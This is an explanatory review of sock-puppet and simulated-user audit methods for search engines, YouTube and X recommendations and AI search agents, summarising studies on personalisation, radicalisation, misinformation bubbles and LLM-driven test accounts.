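# Sock-puppet and simulated-user audits of AI search and recommendation agents

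## What a sock-puppet audit is and what changes when the audited system is an AI agent

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers operate accounts or profiles that pose as users of an online system, then compare what the system gives each one. They use this method because search engines, video platforms and online shops show different people different things, and outsiders can rarely see why. Outsiders normally have black-box access, which means they can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its code, data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

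Researchers have used sock-puppet audits to study search engines and recommender systems for more than a decade. More recently, they have also audited AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out a user's request over several steps. ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Mode both work roughly this way, and both can draw on stored information about the user.

The fake users in such a study are simulated users, meaning programs that stand in for people. Some are scripted accounts, which follow rules the researchers set in advance. Others are LLM-driven accounts, in which a large language model (LLM) chooses each action based on a persona, a written description of the supposed user's traits, views and habits.

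Much of the interest in auditing agents comes from a possible conflict between stated intent and engagement signals. Stated intent is what the user says they want, in a request or a setting. An engagement signal is behaviour, such as a click, a like or watch time, from which a system infers what the user wants. Social media feeds rely heavily on engagement signals. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) names watch time and daily active users as goals of TikTok's main feed, and reports that Facebook for a while gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. An agent receives its request in plain words, so in principle it could simply do what the user asks. An outsider has to test whether it does so or drifts towards what past behaviour suggests.

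### Five designs for an algorithm audit

The word "audit" in this sense comes from studies that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar audits of internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built and then tuned so that its own flights came up first. They defined an algorithm audit as a systematic investigation, carried out in the public interest, of how a platform's algorithm behaves. Unlike a housing audit, which estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, an algorithm audit usually targets a single company, and Sandvig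 and colleagues expected such companies to resist.

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. This exposes the rules directly, but they doubted it would answer many questions, because code of this size is hard to interpret and some harms appear only when the code runs on particular data. For example, part of Reddit's ranking code was public, but expert programmers still disagreed about what it did.

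In a user survey (also called a "noninvasive user audit"), researchers ask ordinary people what a platform showed them, or collect their searches and results with their consent. This lets researchers observe real use without disturbing the platform, but they don't control the conditions. If poorer users get worse results, the cause may be the algorithm, or those users may search for different things. Faulty memory and embarrassment also distort people's answers.

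In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform repeated requests and records what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix this way. The researcher controls the requests and can cover a great deal of material, but the requests carry no user history, so the audit misses personalisation. A platform's official data interface (its API) can also omit personalisation. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, ran logged-in accounts on YouTube because the recommendations in YouTube's API are not personalised to individual users.

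A sock-puppet audit uses computer programs to simulate users. The researcher chooses each account's traits and actions, including traits that real people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. Meßmer and Degeling distinguish untrained puppets, which are new accounts with no history, from trained ones, which have already consumed a certain kind of content. They caution that even a well-trained puppet depends on the auditor's guesses about how people behave, and that some recommender systems may detect puppets and treat them differently. Sandvig and colleagues also worried that enough false accounts might disturb the algorithm under study.

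A crowdsourced audit uses people, paid or volunteer, instead of programs to carry out set tasks and hand over the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered it the most promising of the five audit designs, largely because hiring a person to use a website looked legally safer than running a program to do the same. If the testers use their own accounts, the account histories are realistic, but the researcher can't control them. Meßmer and Degeling add that volunteers seldom form a representative sample, and that auditors often cannot collect everything that shaped an account several years old.

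### The duplicate account

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a search engine treats men and women differently. She opens one account as a woman and another as a man, keeps everything else the same, and sends one query from both at the same moment. Each account gets ten links, and eight of the links match. The two mismatches don't establish that gender affected the results, because the engine might also have given two women different links.

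So she opens a third account, A′, which is an exact copy of A. If A and A′ also share only eight links, she has no evidence that gender matters. If A and A′ share all ten, query after query, while A and B keep sharing eight, then the system is treating A and B differently, and gender is the only difference she planned. Differences between the outputs for identical simulated users are called baseline noise. Only a difference larger than the baseline noise counts as personalisation.

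A common measure for this is the Jaccard index, the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links across both. Two lists of ten that share eight links contain twelve distinct links, so the index is 8/12, or about 0.67. Identical sets score 1. Auditors measure the gap J(A, A′) − J(A, B), averaged over many queries and days. Since the index does not depend on order, they often add an edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that would turn one list into the other.

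The duplicate control comes from Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), a study of Google Search in the autumn of 2012. They noted that identical queries can return different results because Google updates its index, its data centres are not always in sync, it localises results by IP address, and it runs experiments on its users. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When they searched for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google returned pages about the chain in Hawaii. This carry-over disappeared after about ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between queries. They also sent each query from all accounts at the same time, to the same Google IP address and from neighbouring IP addresses. They then used the duplicate account to measure the remaining noise.

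The study first measured how much personalisation real people received. The team recruited 200 users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had two fresh accounts repeat each user's query in parallel. The real users' results differed from the fresh accounts' results more often than the fresh accounts' differed from each other, by an average of 11.7%. The team then looked for the cause by building accounts that varied one feature at a time and running 120 queries from each account every day for a week. The gender test used one male account, one "other" and two female ones, with the second female account as the duplicate. Only logging in and location had a measurable effect.

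The null results are in some ways more instructive for anyone auditing an agent. Past searches, clicks and browsing made no measurable difference, and Hannak and colleagues' extended version of the study (2017) found the same pattern on Bing. Yet the extended version also cites earlier research by Dou and others in which click histories gave the most accurate personalisation of the methods compared. Google may have made little use of clicks at the time, or used them only for a few minutes. A week of scripted clicking may also have provided too little history. Comparing results with those of a duplicate account cannot show which explanation is right. Although a gap above the noise is evidence of an effect, the lack of one shows only that this particular treatment did not produce an effect large enough to detect.

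A duplicate also doesn't protect against differences that the researcher never planned. Nine of 22 machines that the team rented from one Amazon data centre in Virginia received British links, apparently because Google had placed them in the wrong country. The comparison also cannot detect a slant that all users share. If an auditor had opened three accounts on SABRE, all three would have shown American's flights at the top, and comparing them would have revealed no bias.

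### How an AI search agent produces an answer

When someone asks ChatGPT for a good restaurant nearby, the request reaches the model through a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Memory is stored information about the user that the harness places in the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this information can come from past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

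The model then writes its own search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco. When this user asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". It may also read the first results and send narrower queries. Google's AI Mode breaks a prompt into sub-topics and researches each with many generated queries, a technique called query fan-out (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

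Retrieval comes next. When ChatGPT uses outside search providers, OpenAI sends them the rewritten query and sometimes a general location, but says it does not send IP addresses or account details. If that is right, the information ChatGPT has about a user can influence an outside provider's results only through the location and the wording of the query. Finally, the model selects pages to rely on and writes the answer, usually with citations.

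| Step | Where stated intent can enter | Where engagement signals can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message | Not directly |
| Memory lookup | Standing instructions, and facts the user asked the agent to keep | Past bookings, searches or viewing, if the agent has access to them |
| Query writing | The terms of the request | Habits in memory that become search terms |
| Retrieval | The wording of the query | Possibly the ranking itself, if it uses clicks |
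| Selection of sources | The model's reading of the request | Any habits still in the model's context |
| Written answer | The request, and later corrections | Habits in context, and past users' reactions if the company trains on them |

The retrieval row is tentative because OpenAI discloses only that it ranks results by "multiple factors". Memory lookup is the best-documented entry point for engagement. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) reported Google's January 2026 announcement that its Gemini assistant could draw on a user's Gmail, Search, Photos and YouTube data. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes the model looking up past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". This infers a preference from behaviour, and the inference may be wrong if, for example, the user booked the restaurant for a client.

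Some inputs fall between the two categories. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* explains that when AI Mode misreads users, they can correct it in a follow-up message or give the response a thumbs down. The follow-up is stated intent, while the thumbs down is deliberate but leaves the system to infer what was wrong. Stored memories are also hard to classify, because a note that someone likes steak could come from a remark or from a series of bookings.

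An auditor can still partly separate the two by making them conflict. The auditor gives one account a history of steakhouse bookings and another a history of vegan ones, then adds a duplicate of each. All four accounts ask first for "somewhere good for dinner" and then, in a fresh conversation, for a vegan restaurant. The vague request tests whether history has any influence, which is hardly a fault when the user has said so little. The explicit request is more informative. If the steakhouse accounts get more meat-heavy suggestions than the vegan accounts, by more than the duplicates differ, then past behaviour has shifted the agent's answer away from what the user asked for. With black-box access, the auditor still won't know whether this happened when the agent wrote its search query, chose its sources or wrote the answer.

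### What differs from auditing a feed

Baseline noise is a larger problem with an agent. A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same account can ask the same question twice and get two answers. The randomness also compounds, because a slightly different query retrieves different pages, which lead to a different answer. One duplicate account gives the auditor only one sample of this variation. A sound comparison needs many runs per account, so that the auditor can compare the variation within each account to the difference between accounts.

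The outputs are also harder to compare. The Jaccard index still works for the links an answer cites, but two answers can cite the same five pages and recommend opposite things. Auditors have to decide what counts as a difference (a different restaurant in first place, a missing warning, a change of tone) and then code the text for it, which adds errors.

On a feed, a simulated user acts by watching, scrolling and clicking. Lahsaini and colleagues, for example, gave their trained YouTube accounts a history by having each watch between 70 and 130 videos. With an agent, the simulated user has to talk. A script can send the same messages from every account, but it will sound odd once the agent asks a question the script doesn't cover. An LLM-driven account can reply sensibly, but it adds a second source of randomness. Hannak and colleagues removed carry-over with an eleven-minute wait, but conversations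 normally rely on carry-over, and with memory switched on it can last for months. This undermines the use of a duplicate account, because once A and A′ have received different first answers, their histories are no longer identical, and anything the agent remembers from those chats may push them further apart.

The auditor cannot read the memory in full either. ChatGPT provides a summary of what it remembers and a list of the sources behind a personalised response, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details and the list may not show every factor. Researchers who build their own agent can write its memory themselves, but then they aren't testing the commercial product. Auditors of ChatGPT can partly work around the problem by asking the same account the same question in a normal chat and in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" mode, which uses no memories or custom instructions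 and creates no new memories. OpenAI reserves an exception for limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

Finally, the system may change in the middle of a study. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) noted in *Auditing Algorithms*, a review of the field, that content curated by algorithms is hard to study because it is dynamic and ephemeral. With an agent, a company can also replace the model, the harness or the memory system, and outsiders may learn little about it. When ChatGPT began to use memories in its search queries, the trade publication Search Engine Land noted that the announcement gave little detail. Changes also reach users at different times. OpenAI released a recent memory update first to paying users in the United States, with other countries and cheaper plans to follow over the coming weeks. Two accounts on different plans could therefore run on different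 memory systems, and an auditor who overlooked this might mistake an effect of the rollout for an effect of the persona. Keeping all accounts on one plan in one country, and running them side by side with their duplicates, removes most of that risk. The findings may still go out of date. Hannak and colleagues warned that even their findings about a search engine without chat memory might be accurate only for a short time.

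## Audits of YouTube with scripted accounts

By the late 2010s, journalists and campaign groups were accusing YouTube of drawing viewers step by step towards extreme politics. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for such a path in 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political groups. The alt-right promotes white nationalism. The alt-lite shares many of the alt-right's hostilities, such as those towards feminists and immigrants, but claims to reject white supremacy. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is the mildest of the three. Between May and July 2019 the team also collected more than two million of YouTube's video and channel recommendations. A viewer who followed these could easily get from Intellectual Dark Web channels to alt-lite content, but could reach alt-right videos only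 through the channel recommendations.

This crawl did not test personalisation. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that their recommendations "do not account for personalization", as quoted by Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication on online video. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) places the study among those that used accounts without any watch history. The crawl showed that YouTube's links connect milder channels to more extreme ones. Because it did not compare accounts with different histories, it could not show whether YouTube would steer a regular alt-lite viewer towards the more extreme channels more often than a newcomer.

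Ribeiro and colleagues also processed more than 72 million comments to follow real people between channels. Haroon and colleagues summarise the result as showing that many users moved from moderate channels to extreme ones. But researchers can't tell from a comment how its author found the video. Tubefilter reported that when Ribeiro presented the work at a conference, he agreed that it was hard to make strong causal claims about YouTube's responsibility.

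### Accounts with a political history

Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that each built up a watch history by playing 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece. Each puppet's videos were a random sample from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right.

To place a video in a category, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed, and computed

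Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. If the people who tweeted a video follow 15 of the right-wing accounts and 5 of the left-wing ones, its slant is 10/20, or 0.5. That counts as right, since the very-right category starts at 0.6. The team left out videos with 12 or fewer such follows.

The puppets relied on browser cookies to carry their history instead of signing in to Google accounts, because Google requires phone verification for each account. In training they watched 9.9 million videos (counting repeats) from 1,256 channels, and the training and testing phases together covered 120,073 channels.

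In testing, each puppet first recorded its YouTube homepage. It then opened a random training video and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps, as YouTube's autoplay would.

| Measure | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage recommendation falls in the puppet's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight homepage recommendations fall in it | 33.6% | 48.0% |
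| First homepage recommendation comes from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Share of own-category videos after 20 steps, compared with the start | About the same | 37% higher |
| Average slant of own-category videos along the trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |
| Recommendations from "problematic" channels along the trail | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Training clearly affected the homepages, especially those of puppets trained on right-wing videos. Puppets trained on centrist videos also got homepages that leaned right, with 44.4% of their first recommendations right or very right and 30.1% centrist. The team then trained about thirty more puppets on 40% very-left, 20% centrist and 40% very-right videos, and those homepages also leaned heavily right. Haroon and colleagues see this as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm. It might also reflect which political videos are popular on YouTube,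 since the homepage mixes personal recommendations with trending ones.

The evidence for radicalisation is much weaker. The average slant barely changed along the trail, but it had little room to change because it covers only videos in the puppet's own category. For a very-right puppet, those videos all score between 0.6 and 1. A shift from right to very-right videos would therefore appear in the share of very-right videos rather than in the average slant, and that share did rise for the very-right puppets.

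The "problematic" channels come from lists that earlier researchers compiled. They include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also socialist and religious conservative ones, so the label is broad. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Over a whole trail, 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one such channel (40% of the very-right puppets, 32% of the left and centrist ones). After the tenth step the share fell, probably because the lists cover fewer of the channels found that deep. None of these channels had appeared in the training videos, so the puppets first encountered them through YouTube's recommendations.

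### Entering and leaving a misinformation bubble

Haroon and colleagues' puppets simulated the same tastes throughout. In *Auditing YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a viewer's habits change. Their article extends a 2021 conference paper by Matus Tomlein and colleagues.

An audit in March 2021 used 50 scripted accounts, ten for each of five conspiracy theories: that the US authorities were behind the 9/11 attacks or knew of them in advance, that NASA staged the moon landing, that aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals ("chemtrails"), that the earth is flat, and that vaccines cause conditions such as autism. Each account signed in and watched 40 videos promoting its theory, then 40 debunking it, playing each video for up to 30 minutes. It recorded the recommendations beside each video and on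 the homepage, and ran five searches after every second video. The team used ten accounts per theory because recommendations varied even between identical accounts, which had shared only about 70% of their recommended videos in a trial.

The team scored each video +1 if it promoted misinformation, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked misinformation, then averaged the scores in each list. A list of ten with four promoting videos, five neutral and one debunking scores 0.3. For search results, they weighted the average by rank, so the top result of ten counts ten times as much as the last. A misinformation filter bubble has formed if the list's score rises while an account watches promoting videos, and it has burst if the score falls again while the account watches debunking videos.

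The table gives the scores at the start, after the promoting videos, and after the debunking videos. A dagger marks a statistically significant change from the previous score.

| Theory | Recommendations beside the video | Homepage |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 → 0.42† → 0.07† | −0.15 → 0.03† → 0.00 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 → 0.05 → −0.15† | −0.23 → −0.06† → −0.40† |
| Flat earth | −0.17 → −0.06 → −0.47† | −0.11 → −0.06 → −0.38† |
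| Moon landing | −0.20 → −0.40 → −0.42 | −0.15 → −0.15 → −0.34† |
| Vaccines | −0.10 → 0.04† → −0.37† | −0.22 → −0.26 → −0.53† |

A bubble therefore formed in four of these ten cases: beside the video for 9/11 and vaccines, and on the homepage for 9/11 and chemtrails. Three of the four burst, but the 9/11 homepage stayed worse than it had been at the start. No bubble formed in search results for any theory, and the flat-earth results improved while the accounts were watching flat-earth videos. The lack of bubbles in search agrees with Hannak and colleagues' finding that past clicks made no measurable difference on Google Search.

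The homepage scores are less reliable than the others because a machine-learning classifier labelled most of the homepage videos. The team labelled 2,914 videos by hand, including all the search results. In tests, the classifier identified 65% of the promoting videos, and 68% of the videos it marked as promoting were marked correctly.

Scores mostly changed steadily as the accounts watched more videos in the promoting phase, as Srba and colleagues had expected. But on most topics they fell abruptly after the first debunking video, when the account had watched 40 videos promoting conspiracy theories and only one debunking them. Either YouTube gives great weight to the latest video, or the recommendations beside a video depend mainly on that video and little on the viewer's history. The design cannot separate these explanations for the sidebar recommendations, because the accounts collected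 their "before" lists beside promoting videos and their "after" lists beside debunking ones.

The team also compared their results with a mid-2019 audit that used the same theories and many of the same videos. They expected less misinformation after YouTube's announced improvements, but found no significant change overall. Recommendations had improved on the moon landing and worsened on vaccines. It is hard for an outsider to tell why, because the videos on the site had changed too. For example, some chemtrails results were about a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title.

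### Telling YouTube what to stop showing

In all these audits, the accounts signaled preferences only by watching videos. YouTube also has buttons that viewers can use to say what they don't want, and Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested those buttons against watch history in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Of the YouTube audits described here, theirs comes closest to directly testing stated intent against engagement signals.

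One audit in August 2022 used 140 signed-in accounts, of which 139 finished. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively attacks religion), the political left or the political right. The assigned topic grew from 2–11% of homepage recommendations to 20–37%. Each account then made 40 attempts to remove the topic from its recommendations, all using the same method.

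Pressing "Not interested" on a recommended video cut the topic's share of the homepage the most, by 88% on average, and the cut was significant on all four topics. Deleting videos from the watch history cut the share by 77%, "Don't recommend channel" by 49%, and watching neutral news by only 38%. Among the accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose by 32% on average, which was not statistically significant. On the political left topic, it rose from 20% to 34% in these accounts, which gives an idea of how noisy the measurements are. Each of these percentages is based on five accounts with ten recommendations each.

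The "Not interested" accounts kept their entire watch history, so a stated preference overrode their engagement with 40 videos. The button also affected recommendations beyond the videos on which the accounts had pressed it. After "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels almost disappeared from the homepage, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of it. After "Not interested", such channels filled at most 10%. YouTube seems to have applied "Not interested" to the whole topic, although the button refers to a single video.

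However, no method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video on any topic. For antitheism, the topic's share rose from 40% to 48% after the account pressed "Not interested".

This appears to contradict Srba and colleagues, whose accounts did improve the recommendations beside their videos. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to study design. Their accounts loaded the same on-topic video each time they collected recommendations, whereas the accounts in the earlier audit had moved from a promoting video to a debunking one. Together, the two studies suggest that the sidebar depends more on the current video than on the viewer's earlier actions. A viewer who clicks "not interested" and then opens another video on the topic will probably see more videos on that topic beside it.

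Liu and colleagues did not simulate the harder case of a user who presses "Not interested" but keeps clicking on the videos. Their accounts stopped watching their topic once they began pressing buttons, so their stated intent conflicted only with past engagement. Few people would also press a button 40 times in a row, as the accounts did. An earlier Mozilla Foundation study, in which real users pressed such buttons through a browser extension, found that users generally thought YouTube's controls ineffective. In Liu and colleagues' survey of US adults, weighted to match YouTube's audience, about 44% had not heard of the "Not interested" button.

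### Which design choices change the result

If changing the video on screen can reverse a finding, other design choices may matter too. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested several of these choices one at a time. They trained puppets on 32 videos, opened a "seed" video, and followed recommendations ten steps deep along five paths. For each pair of designs, they used duplicate puppets to measure baseline noise and compared whole trees of recommendations instead of lists of links.

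Chandio and colleagues first compared the effect of the training set of 32 videos with that of the seed, the single video that followed it. One training set consisted of obscure videos, averaging about 25,000 views each, and the other of popular videos on the same subjects, averaging 5.9 million. One seed was obscure and the other popular. Changing the whole training set shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 0.84 million views with the popular seed and 1.82 million with the obscure one, beyond the noise. Changing only the seed shifted it by 1.51 million or 2.87 million, depending on the training set. The seed could therefore have more influence than the whole training set, which they call a recency bias. However, they used only one seed of each kind, so some of the difference may come from peculiarities of those two videos. Haroon and colleagues avoided that problem by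 drawing their seeds at random from thousands of videos.

The seed video is roughly equivalent to the user's latest message to an AI agent, and the training set is similar to the agent's memory. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of memory should therefore use the same final request for every account, as Liu and colleagues did with their seed video.

Puppets that signed in and puppets that only kept cookies received similar recommendations. This supports Haroon and colleagues' decision to do without accounts, which makes large audits much cheaper. However, the comparison used only four trees of each kind, and its margin of error allows for a difference of nearly a million views in either direction. Watching less of each training video also made no detectable difference. Chandio and colleagues conclude that watching 10% of a video has the same effect as watching all of it, but they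 compared only 100% with 50%, 50% with 25%, and 25% with 10%, so several small differences could add up.

Chandio and colleagues also checked whether clearing an account's history makes it fit for reuse. Srba and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had both relied on this, the former after a short trial that found no carry-over from the deleted history. Chandio and colleagues found that recommendations after clearing differed clearly from those of an account that kept its history, so clearing removes at least part of the training. They did not claim that a cleared account is equivalent to a new one, and one of Liu and colleagues' results gives reason for caution. Their "delete" accounts removed 40 videos from the history, nearly everything they had watched, yet antitheism still made up 24% of the homepage, against 11% before the experiment, though with five accounts this may be noise.

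Depth had the largest effect. Across 96 trees, recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. A one-step audit and a ten-step audit would therefore produce different results for the same system. If long trails generally lead towards less popular videos, some of the growth in problematic channels that Haroon and colleagues saw may have little to do with politics.

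### Bots that copy a real viewer

The audits above all used puppets with invented viewing habits. Few people watch 100 videos in a row from one political category, and an account that does so may receive recommendations that almost nobody else would. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) instead used bots with viewing histories taken from real people.

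The study used the browsing records of 87,988 Americans in a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers drew 24,871 sequences of 120 YouTube videos from these records. Only 1.12% of the sequences consisted mostly of far-right news, so the researchers over-sampled them. The main experiment used 125 sequences, 93 from far-right viewers and 32 from centrists.

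For each sequence, four signed-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a different rule for 60 videos: take the top "up next" recommendation, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The team scored each video by the politics of its channel and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the control's. A positive result means the person's own choices were more partisan than YouTube's recommendations.

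The result was positive for all three rules. It was largest for the homepage (0.047), followed by "up next" (0.029) and the random sidebar choice (0.016). The bots hardly differed for centrist viewers. The gap widened with the number of far-right videos in the shared history, so following only YouTube's recommendations would have moderated the viewing of the heaviest far-right viewers the most. The gap did not change as the bots continued along their trails. A supplementary experiment found similar results for far-left viewers.

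A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Their sidebar recommendations looked like those of any centrist within about 30 videos. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but still showed an occasional far-right video after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's. These results fit those of Haroon and colleagues, who found the clearest political matching on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues, who could change only the homepage with YouTube's buttons. Viewing history appears to affect mainly the homepage, while the sidebar depends on what the viewer is watching now.

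### Why bots and viewer panels disagree

Panel studies record what real people watch over many months. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, such studies have found that, on average, viewing of radical content does not rise over time or during a session, and that it is correlated with visits to similar material elsewhere on the web. This suggests that people bring their preferences with them. Audits with bots have repeatedly found politically skewed recommendations. These findings can both be right, because panel studies measure what people watch and bot audits measure what YouTube recommends.

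In an example with invented numbers, half of a viewer's last 60 videos were far-right, and he then chooses another 60 with the same mix. A bot with his history that always accepts the next recommendation gets 20% far-right videos, and a bot with a centrist history gets almost none. An auditor who has only the two bots will correctly report that YouTube recommends far-right videos to far-right viewers. A researcher who has only the panel's records of real viewing will correctly report that the man's viewing hasn't become more extreme. It takes both his real viewing and the bot with his history to see that following the recommendations would have reduced his far-right viewing from 50% to 20%.

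Haroon and colleagues' homepage results are ambiguous in the same way. Their very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, and 65.5% of their first recommendations were very right. This is strong political matching compared with the centrist puppets' 24.1%, but the recommendations were still less extreme than the puppets' own viewing history, which was 100% very right. This kind of audit can establish that a system responds to a user's history. To conclude that the system makes a user's consumption more extreme, the auditor also needs to know what the user would have chosen without it.

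A bot that always follows recommendations also leaves out the viewer's choice to refuse them. Haroon and colleagues note that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they had no data on what real users click. Their finding that 36.1% of puppets encountered a problematic channel therefore describes what YouTube offered on a 20-step trail. A panel of real viewers will show few such encounters if most of them ignore these recommendations or stop watching long before they appear. One in five of the puppets was also "very right", whereas such viewers are so rare in a representative panel that they hardly affect the average.

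Panels, by contrast, record what people clicked but not what YouTube offered. If YouTube kept recommending extreme videos to viewers who declined them, the panel data would look the same as they do now.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' design deals with much of this, but their conclusion that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch is stronger than the experiment can fully support. The control bot replays the viewing history of a real person who was getting YouTube's recommendations at the time, so some of what they count as preference may be the result of earlier recommendations. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Videos were scored by channel, and about 20% of them had no score. The findings also don't cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. Ribeiro and colleagues collected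 their recommendations in the middle of that year, so the two studies may not describe the same system.

The bots also don't represent the many real viewers who read the list of recommendations and pick what appeals to them. The control ignored YouTube's current recommendations, and the other three accepted them by a fixed rule. A far-right viewer who always picks the most partisan of 30 suggestions could end up watching videos far more extreme than the average suggestion, and both the recommendations and his preferences would have contributed. A script can't easily imitate that kind of choice, which is one reason researchers have begun to let language models decide what an account watches.

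## Field experiments with LLM-driven accounts on a live feed

In *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to decide how their accounts on X (formerly Twitter) responded to each post. They ran the accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. For each post in an account's feed, their software sent GPT-4o a persona along with the post's text, its author's name and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. GPT-4o chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and a browser script carried out the action. GPT-4o judged each post with no record of its earlier choices, so the persona could not drift as it might in a long conversation.

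The study used 14 personas. The team sampled their age, gender, race, education and home city to resemble the US population, with ages weighted towards those of the platform's users. Each persona belonged to one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Eight leaned left and six leaned right. One was a Black woman under 30 in Tennessee who had a bachelor's degree and belonged to the "Outsider Left", a young group that votes Democratic but doesn't much like the party.

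The team planned 80 accounts for each persona. Twenty baseline accounts had a visible profile that matched the persona. Another 20 appeared to be in a different place, 20 gave a birth date in a different age group, and 20 had a name suggesting a different gender. For the young woman in Tennessee, 20 accounts seemed to be in Arizona, 20 seemed to belong to someone over 65, and 20 had a man's name. GPT-4o still chose its actions as the young woman in Tennessee in all 80 accounts.

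### Separating who a user is from what the user does

This design estimates how much a user's feed would change if the platform saw a different profile while the user went on behaving in the same way. For persona p and changed profile k, the quantity is

τ(p, k) = E[Y | profile k, policy p] − E[Y | baseline profile, policy p]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, and E is the expected value. The policy is the rule that turns each post into an action, which here is GPT-4o with one fixed prompt. If toxic posts average 4% for the baseline accounts and 5% for the accounts with a man's name, the estimated effect of the name is one percentage point for this persona. The estimate is conditional on the policy and may differ for another persona.

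Many earlier audits could not make this comparison because they defined an account's traits by its behaviour. Haroon and colleagues' "very-right" puppets were very right only in the sense that they had watched very-right videos, so their results can't show whether YouTube would treat an older conservative differently from a younger one who watches the same things. Studies of real people have a related problem, because researchers often infer a person's politics from clicks, which depend partly on what the platform offered. Morosini and colleagues fix the persona's politics before the account sees any posts.

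Scripted accounts can also separate profile from behaviour. Hannák and colleagues varied the gender set on Google accounts while sending the same queries from each one. The LLM-driven accounts on X go further because their behaviour can respond to what the feed contains. Researchers can't script which posts to click on because they don't know in advance which posts will appear.

Two accounts with the same policy won't necessarily perform the same actions. If X shows one account an angry post about immigration and its replica a post about football, GPT-4o may open the replies to the first and ignore the second, and X can then use that difference to choose the next posts. So τ includes the direct effect of the profile and everything that follows from it. This is reasonable to measure, since real users' feeds develop the same way, but it doesn't isolate the weight X's ranking gives to age or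 gender.

### What the algorithmic feed added

X has two main feeds. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The "For You" feed is ranked by an algorithm and also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Each simulated user spent four sessions a day on each feed. The team then calculated an amplification ratio for each kind of content:

A = (share of the For You feed ÷ share of the Following feed − 1) × 100%

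They averaged each account's daily shares before averaging across accounts, so that very active accounts did not dominate. An amplification of zero means both feeds contain the same share of a given type of post. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed, so an amplification of 39.2% implies that they made up about 5.4% of the For You feed, or roughly three extra toxic posts in every 200.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts (95% interval) | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
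|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
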